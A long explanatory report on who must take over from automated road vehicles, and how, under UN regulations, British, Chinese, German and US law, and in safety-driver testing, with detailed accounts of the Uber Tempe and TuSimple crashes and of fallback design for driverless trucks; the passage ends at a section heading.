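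Some governments doubted that the revisions were justified. China's representative at GRVA asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions before amending them, and Norway's raised a similar question. The chair of the task force replied that each series was meant to add uses, not to correct safety deficiencies. This explains the rapid revisions but does not provide the evidence China had asked for. Norway welcomed the better driver monitoring but warned that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres may bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

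ETSC makes the related objection that a driver can watch the road while thinking about something else. UNECE concedes in its introduction to Regulation 171 that monitoring can detect physical signs of disengagement but can't directly assess the driver's mental engagement. Better eye-tracking would catch more drivers looking at phones, but would be less useful for detecting inattention in a driver who is staring ahead after four hours on the same motorway.

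The next dispute is about where hands-off driving should be allowed. A proposal described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) would let systems operate on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h without asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel. In May 2026, China's expert objected that this category does not fit the country's road classification, and Norway's expert asked what safety benefit it would bring. GRVA sent an amended version to a vote in November 2026, according to the session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*.

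### Looking away under UN Regulation 157

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* covers "automated lane keeping systems", which are Level 3 systems for highways. The driver may stop watching the road while one is engaged, where national traffic law allows it. The regulation's term for a takeover request is "transition demand".

The first version, in force from January 2021, allowed these systems on highways at up to 60 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. That made them useful mainly in traffic jams. The 01 series, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions for lane changes. It took effect in January 2023. Heavy trucks benefit from this increase only up to about 90 km/h, where European law requires their speed limiters to be set.

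Regulation 157 at first applied only to passenger cars. Vehicle manufacturers proposed extending it to heavy vehicles, and later amendments added goods vehicles. A 2025 supplement restricts lane changes by the heaviest trucks and buses to roads where the target lane has a speed limit for every category of vehicle, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. The likely concern is that on a road such as an unrestricted stretch of German autobahn, a car could approach from behind faster than the truck's system can allow for.

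Suppose a truck is driving itself at 90 km/h and needs the driver to take over. The timeline below shows what happens if the driver does nothing.

| Time after the request | What the vehicle does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Issues the request, switches off built-in displays that the driver was using for other activities, and keeps driving |
| By 4 seconds | Makes the warning stronger |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | May begin its own stopping manoeuvre, with hazard lights on |
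| About 16 seconds | Comes to a standstill, if it brakes at 4 m/s² from second 10 |

Unlike the times in Regulation 171, which are maximums, the 10 seconds in Regulation 157 are a minimum. A Level 3 truck must keep driving for at least that long to give the driver time to take over. The driver can take over sooner, which ends the automation.

For a planned event, such as the end of the highway, the system must request a takeover early enough that it could still stop in time if the driver never responded. At 90 km/h, a truck travels 250 metres in the first 10 seconds and another 78 metres while braking at 4 m/s², so the request has to come at least 328 metres ahead. At 130 km/h, a van would need about 524 metres. Gentler braking would require more distance.

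The regulation guarantees the driver 10 seconds in ordinary cases, but an unexpected event may leave less time. The system must then issue the request as soon as it detects the problem, and if a collision is imminent, it must brake or evade without waiting for the driver. After a severe failure, it may also begin to stop the vehicle before the 10 seconds are up.

The system must also check that the driver can respond. It must issue a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat or unfastens the belt, and it monitors signs of alertness such as blinking or deliberate movements. If it detects too few, it warns the driver, and if the driver still seems unavailable after 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request. These checks matter because Zhang's truck experiments showed that 10 seconds is enough for an alert driver but not always for a sleepy one.

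UNECE requires the system to suspend on-board displays when it issues a takeover request, which removes a film or game from the dashboard. The rule is of limited use for deliveries because a courier's phone or parcel scanner is not part of the van and stays on. In the truck studies, holding a device slowed drivers most.

### The UN regulation on automated driving systems

Regulation 157 covers only highway systems, so UNECE has written a broader regulation for automated driving. It applies to goods vehicles of every size, passenger vehicles and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

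Countries approved the text in June 2026 in two votes, one under the 1958 agreement and one under a second treaty. The vote under the second treaty involved 13 countries, including the United States, Canada and China, which are outside the 1958 agreement, according to AFP's report in CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. A country that votes for a global technical regulation under the second treaty must consider adopting the rules into its own law, but does not have to adopt them.

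As of October 2026, the regulation is not yet in force. A notice by the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object. The draft, numbered 185, becomes law on adoption unless more than one-fifth of the parties object, which would take 13 of the 62. GRVA's secretary told AFP that he expected it to take effect in January 2027. UN News (2026) reported in June that it would take effect in roughly one month, but the treaty's timetable rules that out.

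The new global regulation differs from Regulation 157 in relying on a safety case rather than a single pass mark, according to law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. Manufacturers must use simulation, track tests and trials on real roads to show that the system drives at least as well as a competent human. For takeover, this probably means that a manufacturer has to justify how much warning its drivers need. UNECE was still amending the draft's fallback requirements in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*.

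A safety case could suit delivery vehicles better than one time budget for all drivers, because a manufacturer could test couriers in vans and truckers in heavy cabs and set a different budget for each. But the approval authority has to judge whether those tests were realistic, which is harder than checking that a system meets a 10-second minimum.

### Great Britain's user-in-charge

UN regulations cover vehicles and leave each country to decide what the person in the driver's seat must do. Great Britain has set out those duties most explicitly, in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The government has been aiming to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

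The Act creates a legal role, the "user-in-charge", for a person who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it while an authorised self-driving feature is driving. A feature qualifies only if the vehicle can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene. A Level 2 van does not meet this test, so the Act does not protect its driver.

While the feature is driving, the user-in-charge is generally immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives. If the van runs a red light, the government-authorised company responsible for the system (the "authorised self-driving entity") faces regulatory action instead. The user-in-charge still has duties unrelated to driving, such as insurance and the condition of the vehicle. A delivery worker would still be responsible for a badly secured load.

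The Act defines a transition demand as a demand that the user-in-charge take control by the end of a set period. The vehicle must communicate the demand in a way the user can perceive, allow enough time for the user to prepare and take control, and keep driving safely and legally in the meantime. If the user fails to take over, the vehicle must still deal with the situation safely. The Act does not specify the period in seconds, so its length depends on the requirements for each authorisation.

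Immunity generally continues during the transition period. It ends when the user takes control or the period runs out, whichever comes first. A user who ignores the demand to take control can then be liable as a driver, even if they never did so.

Compensation is handled separately, under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The insurer pays the victims of a crash that an automated vehicle caused while driving itself, and the victims do not have to prove what failed in the software. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else at fault.

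### China and the United States

China treats driver assistance much as Regulation 171 does. In July 2025, its Ministry of Public Security stressed that the driver is ultimately responsible when using the assistance systems on the market. China was still developing a national standard corresponding to Regulation 171 in January 2026, according to the GRVA records at GlobalAutoRegs.

For Level 3, Shenzhen's 2022 regulation on connected vehicles places more duties on the driver than the British Act does. The driver must sit in the driver's seat, monitor the vehicle and its surroundings, and take over immediately on request. This reduces the main benefit of Level 3, which is that the driver can do something else. If the vehicle is at fault in a crash, the driver is liable first and may then seek compensation from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash. China's mandatory national standard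 will not apply until July 2027.

The United States appears to have no federal standard that sets a takeover time, a sequence of warnings or a minimum delay before a Level 3 vehicle stops. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards and do not need government approval before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. A truck maker can therefore choose a takeover time of 5 seconds or 15, and the government may not examine that choice until something has gone wrong.

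US crash reporting covers the moments after a takeover. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes if a Level 2 or automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company can't leave out a crash just because the system switched off two seconds earlier. ETSC wants Europe to build something similar, because the European Union has no central agency that monitors such crashes.

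State law determines who is responsible. Florida, for instance, generally treats an engaged automated driving system as the vehicle's operator under its traffic laws, even when a person is aboard. After a takeover, a court would have to apply the state's ordinary rules on negligence and defective products.

### Who is to blame seconds after a request

Suppose a van is driving itself at 90 km/h and issues a takeover request. The courier drops a scanner, grabs the wheel 2 seconds after the request and swerves. The van hits a car in the next lane when the courier has been driving for only 2 seconds.

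The case for holding the courier responsible begins with the condition that Level 3 sets: the courier could look away only if they stayed ready to take over. They got a clear warning, and the van would have kept driving for several more seconds while they checked the mirror. If the law excused whatever drivers do just after a takeover, they would also have less reason to stay alert.

The opposing argument is that drivers usually reach the controls before they fully understand the traffic, so they can be in control before they are ready. The system also triggers the takeover, usually because the situation has become too difficult for it to handle.

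Making responsibility depend on who has control may also reward the wrong behaviour. Under the British Act, a user-in-charge who takes the wheel after 2 seconds generally loses immunity 8 seconds earlier than one who uses a full 10-second transition period. A cautious fleet operator might therefore train its couriers to look around before touching the wheel. That would be good advice when the van can keep driving safely, but not when it is about to hit something it has not detected.

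British courts judge careless driving by comparing the driver with a competent and careful one, taking into account the circumstances the driver could be expected to know about. A court could therefore accept that a careful driver who had just looked up would not yet have seen the car alongside. The courier would still face an investigation and perhaps a trial, and the outcome would depend on what the court thought a careful person could notice in 2 seconds.

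Germany's Road Traffic Act sets a more flexible duty. The driver of a Level 3 vehicle may turn their attention away from the road, but must stay receptive and resume control "without undue delay" when the system requests it or when obvious circumstances require it. Whether a delay of 2 or 8 seconds is undue depends on the case.

In Shenzhen, the courier would be in a weaker position, because the local rules required them to watch the road throughout. If the van was at fault, the courier might have to pay compensation first and then claim it back from the manufacturer. In the United States, the crash would be within NHTSA's 30-second reporting window and would have to be reported if it was serious enough, but the report would not settle who was to blame. The injured driver could sue the courier for negligence, the manufacturer for a defective system, or both.

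At Level 2, the courier would be responsible throughout and would not have been allowed to look at the scanner. ETSC objects on safety grounds, because the newer systems blur the line between assistance and automation while the driver stays fully responsible. Its automation specialist, Frank Mütze, says it is "a recipe for disaster" to have people monitor a machine for long periods and then intervene in a split second. Manufacturers can answer that the driver knows the rules and gets repeated warnings. That answer is stronger for a driver who ignored three warnings than for one who was watching the road and had a second to respond to a failure the system never detected.

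In both Britain and the United States, employers generally have to pay for harm that their employees negligently cause at work, so a courier's company would often bear the cost of a civil claim. The courier would still have to serve any driving ban or prison sentence personally. Employers also influence the risk, since they choose the van, the delivery schedule and the courier's handheld device.

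Recorded data can settle some disputes about a takeover. The new UN regulation requires vehicles to store safety-relevant data about automated driving, according to UN News. A log could show that a courier swerved two seconds after the system asked them to take over. To decide whether the swerve was careless, a court would also need to know what the courier could see when they looked up, and how long a competent driver would have needed to understand it.

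## Safety drivers who supervise a test vehicle

Unlike a Level 3 driver, who waits for a takeover request, a safety driver usually gets none, because the software often doesn't detect its own mistakes. The safety driver has to notice each mistake and correct it at once, so the job depends mainly on whether they are watching when one happens.

In March 2018, a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is the most detailed public account of the safety driver's job. It describes how Uber trained, equipped and supervised its safety drivers. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV, but a safety driver in a delivery van or truck has much the same job.

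### A shift in a test vehicle

Before setting off, safety drivers need to know the route, what the software can't yet do and when they may use it. In Tempe, Uber allowed automated driving at up to 45 mph on urban and rural roads, by day or night, but not on highways or in heavy rain or snow. The software engaged only on routes Uber had mapped, but drivers were responsible for following the other limits, such as those on weather. They also inspected the vehicle, including its sensors, cameras and the knob that switched the automation off.

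To start the system, the driver pulled up a red knob on the centre console and pushed a button behind it. Uber's procedure then called for the driver to hold both hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake. The driver could regain control immediately by steering, braking, accelerating or pushing the knob down. This posture should avoid much of the delay in the Level 3 experiments, where people had to put down a tablet before they could take the wheel.

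The driver also took notes for the engineers on a tablet in the centre of the dashboard, where one or two touches could "tag" a stopped school bus, an odd manoeuvre or an equipment fault. After the driver took over, two icons appeared for 10 seconds so that the driver could mark the situation as potentially hazardous or not. Non-hazardous takeovers usually happened because the software had behaved strangely. The driver pressed an icon if possible, then reported to a supervisor after pulling over or finishing the route.

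After a safety driver takes over, engineers can replay the event to find out what the system would have done. They feed the recorded sensor data to the software, leave out the driver's intervention and simulate the next few seconds. The takeover was probably unnecessary if the simulated vehicle stops in time, and probably prevented a crash if the vehicle hits something. The result becomes less reliable as the simulation departs from what happened. For example, if a cyclist in the recording reacted to the van braking, the engineers have to guess what the cyclist would have done if the van hadn't braked.

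### When to intervene

A safety driver who intervenes early keeps a wide safety margin, but the engineers don't find out whether the software would have handled the situation safely. Uber expected its drivers to intervene in an emergency only if a collision was imminent, not because the software had misclassified an object.

A safety driver who waits for the software to react can quickly run out of stopping distance. Suppose a test van is travelling at 45 mph and a stationary car blocks the lane 60 metres ahead. If the driver brakes immediately, the van must decelerate at 3.4 m/s² to stop in time. If the driver waits one second to see whether the software reacts, the required deceleration rises to 5.1 m/s². After two seconds it is about 10 m/s², more than the roughly 9 m/s² that police calculated for the Uber car on the dry road in Tempe.

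An intervention can also cause a crash. Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test vehicle. In one of the other four, the safety driver hit a parked car after steering away from an oncoming vehicle that had entered the test vehicle's lane.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, the Uber car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route, with one safety driver aboard. The automation had been on for 19 minutes. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone, which she had put at the bottom of the centre console.

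| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What the safety driver did |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Had not yet detected the pedestrian | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected her about 107 metres ahead and classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Still looking down |
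| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and held off braking for one second | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Eyes on the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged when the driver steered | Began steering left |
| 0 | | The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph |

The sensors detected the woman in plenty of time, but the software couldn't predict where she was going. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

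Uber added the one-second hold because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. In an emergency, the software waited while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. It gave no alert during that second. After that, it would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision, not merely to make the impact less severe. Uber had also limited how quickly the braking could build up, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum automated braking of 7 m/s². The software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

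The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and prevent the crash. The road was straight for the last 3.9 seconds, and the streetlights lit her path. The safety driver looked up about one second before impact and started to steer just before the car hit the woman. The driver reacted about as fast as the truck drivers on the German test track did to an alert, so a quicker reaction wouldn't have made up for the 5 seconds the driver had spent looking down.

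Earlier in the trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned the same driver that it was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. But in the crash, the only alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

The car also had an automatic braking system from Volvo, which Uber disabled whenever its own software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes couldn't prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's path. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also restaged the crash on a track with a standard Volvo and a dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

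Uber also simulated the crash with newer software from September 2018. The new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This shows that Uber had fixed a known fault, but it is weak evidence of how the software would handle hazards that the engineers hadn't yet seen.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system. It also found that Uber's poor risk assessment, Uber's weak oversight of its drivers, the pedestrian's crossing the road while impaired, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing contributed to the crash.

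Uber halted road testing the next day. It resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then it had removed the one-second hold, kept Volvo's automatic braking on and changed the software to expect people to cross anywhere.

### Why reliable automation is hard to watch

The safety driver was inattentive well before the crash. She looked down towards the console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the last 3 minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least 3 seconds, long enough for the car to travel 60 metres at 45 mph.

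The NTSB attributes this to "automation complacency", which means watching an automated system too little, typically because it rarely fails. The agency cites research in simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation. People are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail, so monitoring gets harder as the software improves. If dangerous errors occur once every 10,000 miles, a safety driver who covers 100 miles a shift will see one about every 100 shifts. The Tempe driver had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, a total of about 820 miles.

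The Tempe crash is better evidence that people stop watching a system they trust than that they tire after several hours. The safety driver had been driving for only about 45 minutes, and investigators found no evidence of fatigue. Her longest look down, 26.5 seconds, came more than 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road. Attention may also fall over a long shift, but that doesn't explain this crash.

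Uber found 18 safety drivers breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The real number was probably higher, because supervisors seldom reviewed the cab video. Streaming a television show was also a deliberate breach of Uber's rules, but the number of drivers caught suggests that the job was partly to blame, as well as the individual.

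### Crews, cameras, shift limits and training

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other sat beside them and recorded events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person. A tablet had made recording easier, and the company could run more cars with the same number of staff. The change came less than five months before the crash, and other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people (Fortune, 2019).

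A second person can spot a hazard that the driver has missed, and their presence makes it harder for the driver to watch television. When Uber reduced its crew to one, that person had to look away from the road to use the tablet. After the crash, Uber went back to two people and had the one in the passenger seat monitor the road as well.

A camera facing the driver is useful only if somebody acts on what it records. Uber's cars already had one, but investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's video before the crash. Her phone was outside the camera's view, but the video showed her repeatedly glancing down. Uber's later system sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. The system can correct the driver during the trip, but like the monitoring in Level 2 vehicles, it can't detect whether a person staring ahead is paying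 attention.

Before the Tempe crash, Uber allowed up to 10 hours of driving and required a break after 4.5 hours. It later cut time in the driver's seat to 4 hours per shift, with a break after 2 hours. Two crew members can swap seats, so a shorter limit doesn't have to halve the testing day. These limits are a sensible way to keep drivers alert, but the Tempe driver would have met even the stricter ones.

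The safety driver in the Tempe crash was well trained. Uber's course lasted at least three weeks and used motorised dummies that crossed a closed track to teach drivers to look out for jaywalkers. The NTSB ruled out her experience and knowledge of the system as factors in the crash. Uber's new course requires at least 30 hours of instruction and evaluation, and drivers must requalify every year. Such training can teach people how to recover from a hazard, but the Tempe crash suggests that it can't keep them watching the road without active supervision.

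### The TuSimple crash

Even an attentive crew can do little about an error that leaves them only a second or two to react. In April 2022 a truck operated by TuSimple, a US developer of self-driving trucks, suddenly veered left on an Arizona motorway and hit a concrete barrier. A safety driver and an engineer were aboard, and neither was hurt.

TuSimple said the crew had tried to re-engage the automation before it was ready. The truck then carried out an old steering command that the system should have erased. The company called this human error, but a system that carries out an outdated command is also badly designed.

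Much less information is public than for Tempe. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates US trucking companies, opened an investigation, but no official second-by-second timeline of the crew's actions appears to have been published.

A truck that swerves at 2.5 m/s², the limit on sideways acceleration for heavy vehicles in UN Regulation 171, would cross a 3.7-metre lane in roughly 1.7 seconds, and one that turns more sharply would cross it sooner. Drivers on the German test track needed about a second just to begin steering or braking. A safety driver with hands near the wheel might reduce the impact, but could easily be too late to prevent it.

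TuSimple grounded its fleet after the crash and added automatic checks to prevent a similar error. For this kind of fault, a check that stops the system from engaging is more dependable than asking the crew to react faster.

### What California requires of test drivers

The 2026 text of the California DMV's rules makes the company responsible for putting a competent person in the driver's seat. The test driver must be aware of the system and the surrounding traffic, or actively monitor the vehicle, and must be able to take physical control immediately. The driver must also know the technology's limitations, and must obey traffic law even while the software is driving, except when safety requires otherwise.

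Each test driver needs a state permit and must have held a driving licence for the previous three years. They may have no more than one violation point on their record and must not have been at fault in a crash that caused injury or death. A conviction for drink- or drug-driving in the previous ten years disqualifies them. The Tempe driver had two speeding violations in the two years before Uber hired her, so a rule like this could have disqualified her. Uber's rules allowed up to three minor violations in three years.

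Training must include time behind the wheel with an experienced driver and practice in recovering from hazardous situations. Companies must also tailor it to the driver's experience and the maturity of the software.

These test-driver provisions do not require a second crew member, a cab camera or an attention alarm. But the California DMV requires a safety case with every testing application, and its reviewers could ask how the company keeps its drivers attentive. Such a review is more flexible than a fixed rule, but it depends on the reviewers asking about attentiveness.

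### How supervised hours count

California requires test drivers of heavy vehicles to follow the hours-of-service rules, which limit how long commercial drivers may work. The federal rules count all time at the driving controls of a commercial vehicle in operation as driving time. They don't exempt time when software is steering, so an hour spent supervising an automated truck counts as an hour of driving.

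In general, a US truck driver carrying goods may drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour period, after 10 hours off duty, and must take a 30-minute break after 8 hours of driving. A safety driver could legally supervise a truck for almost three times as long as Uber's later limit of 4 hours. The federal limit was designed for people who drive, and there is little reason to think it also suits people who only watch. The California DMV's detailed hours provision applies only if the FMCSA has not set a contrary requirement, which leaves room for change.

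Safety drivers in smaller delivery vans may have no legal limit on their shifts. Federal rules generally cover goods vehicles from 10,001 pounds, which is also where California's heavy-duty category begins. Uber's test cars were lighter than that, so its safety drivers didn't need a commercial licence either. A company testing a light parcel van would probably have to set its own shift limits, although its drivers may have to watch for pedestrians and cyclists on every street.

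### What disengagement counts measure

A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual control during testing. From 2014, California required companies to report each year how often a safety driver had taken control because of a technical failure or another concern. Journalists and investors often divided the miles driven by the number of disengagements and treated the result as a safety score.

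The reports did not support ranking companies by how often their safety drivers intervened. Two companies could test identical software for 100,000 miles each and report very different counts. Drivers told to intervene whenever they feel uneasy might do so 100 times, while drivers told to wait might do so 10 times. The second company would appear to be ten times better, but would probably have taken more risks on the road. Publishing the count as a score also gives companies a reason to discourage early interventions.

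Test routes also differ, and a van that repeats a quiet suburban route will probably need fewer interventions than one in a city centre. California also did not require companies to report simulations, tests on private roads or in other states, or driving under a deployment permit, which allows operation beyond testing. A truck developer that tested mainly in Texas could have almost nothing to report in California.

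California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) counts more than 9 million test miles on public roads from December 2024 to November 2025, and warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies. The previous year's total was 4,498,066 miles, 88 percent of them with a safety driver, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). The total for the year before that also exceeded 9 million. These swings are weak evidence of whether the technology has improved, because the total also changes when a company expands its testing or moves vehicles to a deployment permit.

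### What California collects instead

In February 2026 the California DMV proposed replacing disengagement reports with more specific measures, including system failures, hard braking, traffic violations, crashes, miles travelled and driverless vehicles that get stuck in a traffic lane.

The adopted text requires companies to report each time a test driver takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably. Companies must file these reports monthly, starting 120 days after the regulations take effect, and give the time, location and cause of each failure in plain language. They must report a failure even if their simulation predicts that nothing bad would have happened.

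The new measure leaves out purely precautionary takeovers, which should remove some of the differences between cautious and bold drivers. But companies may still disagree about what counts as a malfunction. In Tempe, the software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, although it never recognised the pedestrian. If the safety driver had braked in time, one company might have reported a failure, while another might have argued that the equipment was working as designed. The California DMV includes situations where the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited", but applying that phrase still requires judgement.

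Hard braking is easier to count because the vehicle can record it automatically. Under the February proposal, a braking event occurs when the vehicle slows by at least 3 m/s while braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. That definition fits delivery vehicles poorly. Many residential streets have lower limits, so a parcel van could brake sharply for a child without creating a reportable event. Heavy trucks also brake less strongly than cars, so a truck could brake at 4.5 m/s² in a close call and stay below the threshold.

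### Does a safety driver make testing look safer?

Critics of supervised testing point out that a good crash record may be due to the safety driver rather than the software, because the record measures the two together. Suppose the software makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles and safety drivers catch 99 out of 100 errors. Over a million miles, the software makes 100 dangerous errors, but the fleet has only one crash. Without the drivers, the same software could crash up to 100 times.

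Developers can supplement the crash record by replaying each takeover in simulation and counting the ones that would have ended in a crash. This is much better than the crash record alone for estimating how the vehicle would perform without a driver, but it depends on the company's own simulator and its assumptions about other road users. The estimate is more convincing if outsiders can examine both the original takeovers and the simulated results.

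Safety drivers can also make the software look worse than it is by intervening unnecessarily. These interventions don't offset the dangerous errors that other interventions conceal. A developer who wants to remove the driver needs to know how often the vehicle would have crashed without one, and can't infer that from a low crash rate with a driver aboard.

Relying on the safety driver can also make the test more dangerous. Uber had technical reasons for disabling Volvo's automatic braking and restricting its own, but this left the safety driver as the main protection in an emergency. While she was looking at her phone, the test car had less protection against hitting a pedestrian than the standard Volvo it was built from.

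## Stopping safely and getting remote help without a driver

Without a safety driver, a truck has no one in the cab to correct the software's mistakes or steer it to the roadside after a breakdown. The vehicle has to perform the fallback itself and reach a minimal risk condition. People can help only remotely, and often only after the truck has stopped.

### From a fault to a stop

A driverless truck first has to detect that something is wrong. Its computers can exchange regular signals, so a missing signal reveals a failure. Software can also compare each command with its result. If it commands a 2-degree turn of the front wheels and a sensor measures half a degree, the steering may be failing. Sometimes the truck is working properly and the problem is outside, such as fog thicker than it is designed to drive in.

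The software then judges what the truck can still do safely. The table gives an example of each response at 65 mph.

| Response | Example of a fault | What the truck still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Continue to a planned stop | One of several overlapping cameras fails | Drive to an exit 5 miles ahead, which takes about 4.6 minutes at full speed |
| Pull over | The main computer fails and a backup takes control | Steer and brake gently (2 m/s²) to a wide shoulder 800 metres ahead, which takes about 35 seconds |
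| Stop in the lane | The steering becomes unreliable | Brake in a straight line (4 m/s²), which takes about 7 seconds and 105 metres |

The right response can change as a fault develops. In a heavy truck, air pressure keeps the parking brakes released, and springs apply them if the pressure falls too far. A truck that heads for the next exit with a slow leak might therefore stop in its lane on the way. The software has to estimate how long the pressure will last and may have to choose a poor shoulder nearby over a good one further on.

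Stopping for every minor fault would also be a mistake. If a dirty lens made each truck in a fleet of 100 pull over once a day, 100 heavy vehicles would stop beside fast traffic every day, when slowing down might have been enough.

The stopping manoeuvre in UN Regulation 157 is for vehicles with a person on board, who can restart the vehicle or call for help afterwards. A driverless truck stays put until it recovers or gets help, either remotely or from a technician on site, so where it stops matters more.

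### Duplicate steering, braking, power and computing

In a conventional truck, the driver is the backup for many automatic and powered systems. A driverless truck needs equipment to replace that backup.

| Function | What a driver can do after a failure | What a driverless truck needs |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Turn the wheel with more effort if the power assistance fails | A second steering motor, or a motor with two independent halves, and a separate controller |
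| Braking | Press a pedal that works through two separate air circuits | A second electronic controller that can apply the brakes |
| Power | Steer and brake by hand without the automation's electricity supply | A second supply, isolated from faults in the first |
| Computing and sensing | Look at the road and decide where to stop | A backup computer with enough working sensors to find a safe place and reach it |

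The backup system only has to work until the truck has stopped, so a simpler computer with fewer sensors may be enough.

A backup component greatly reduces the risk if it fails independently of the main one. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 trucks drives 3 million hours a year and the main steering fails once every 10,000 hours, so the fleet has 300 failures a year. If the backup is equally reliable and each truck needs it for 5 minutes to stop, the backup would also fail during a stop about once in 400 years.

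In practice, one fault can disable both the main steering and its backup. If this happened in one of every 100 main steering failures, perhaps because the two share a power cable, the fleet would lose all steering three times a year. The backup may also have failed earlier without anyone noticing. If technicians tested it once a month, or every 250 hours of driving, the main steering would fail nearly four times a year on trucks whose backup was already dead. Testing before every 10-hour shift would reduce that to about once in seven years. Separate wiring and frequent tests therefore matter as much as the second motor.

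Duplicate hardware also does not protect against a mistake in shared software. Two computers running the program from the Tempe crash would both have kept reclassifying the pedestrian. The fallback does not begin if neither computer detects a fault.

### The danger of stopping in a live lane

California DMV's definition of a minimal risk condition doesn't specify where the vehicle has to stop. A truck that stops in a live lane may be in less danger than one that keeps driving with failing steering, but it is still a serious hazard to the traffic behind it.

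A driver approaching a stopped truck at 65 mph who takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 3.4 m/s² needs about 197 metres to stop. If the truck is just over the crest of a hill and the driver sees it from only 150 metres, the car hits it at about 40 mph. From far away, a stopped truck also looks much like a slow one, so the driver may not realise at once that it isn't moving.

At 25 mph, the same driver would need only about 46 metres. A delivery pod that stops on a residential street may block the road, but approaching drivers have a much better chance of avoiding it.

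A heavy truck is exposed even when it stops on the shoulder. US trailers can be 8.5 feet wide and an interstate's right-hand shoulder is typically 10 feet, so a perfectly parked truck has about 18 inches to spare. Bridges and roadworks may have no usable shoulder. Developers can map good stopping places in advance, but the truck still has to check that the chosen place is empty.

### Warning triangles and the driver who isn't there

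US federal rules require the driver of a stopped commercial truck to switch on the hazard lights and put out warning devices within 10 minutes, usually three reflective triangles. In the basic pattern, according to Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026), one triangle goes about 10 feet from the truck and another about 100 feet away, both towards approaching traffic, and the third goes 100 feet in the other direction. On a divided highway, all three go behind the truck, the furthest at 200 feet. If a curve or hilltop within 500 feet hides the truck, the driver must put a triangle 100 to 500 feet out in that direction.

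A driverless truck has nobody to put out warning triangles when it stops. At 65 mph, a triangle 200 feet behind the truck gives an approaching driver about 2 seconds' extra notice, and one 500 feet behind gives about 5 seconds.

Aurora, a US developer of driverless trucks, and Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, applied in January 2023 to use flashing lights on the cab instead of warning triangles. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration refused in a decision published in December 2024 (FMCSA, 2024). The agency said it had too little information to judge whether the lights would be as safe as triangles, and that the proposal lacked the monitoring controls needed to ensure highway safety. The lights' position was another problem, according to FreightWaves' *Regulators deny roadside warning exemption for autonomous trucks*. Because they are at the front of a long vehicle, a driver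 coming from behind may see the back of the trailer first.

Aurora sued, then dropped the case in 2025 after FMCSA granted a temporary waiver. In October 2026 the agency granted a five-year exemption, which runs from 7 October 2026 to 7 October 2031. Any operator of Level 4 trucks can use it after notifying the agency and certifying that it meets the conditions. Kodiak AI, another driverless-truck developer, plans to use the exemption.

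### The evidence for the beacons

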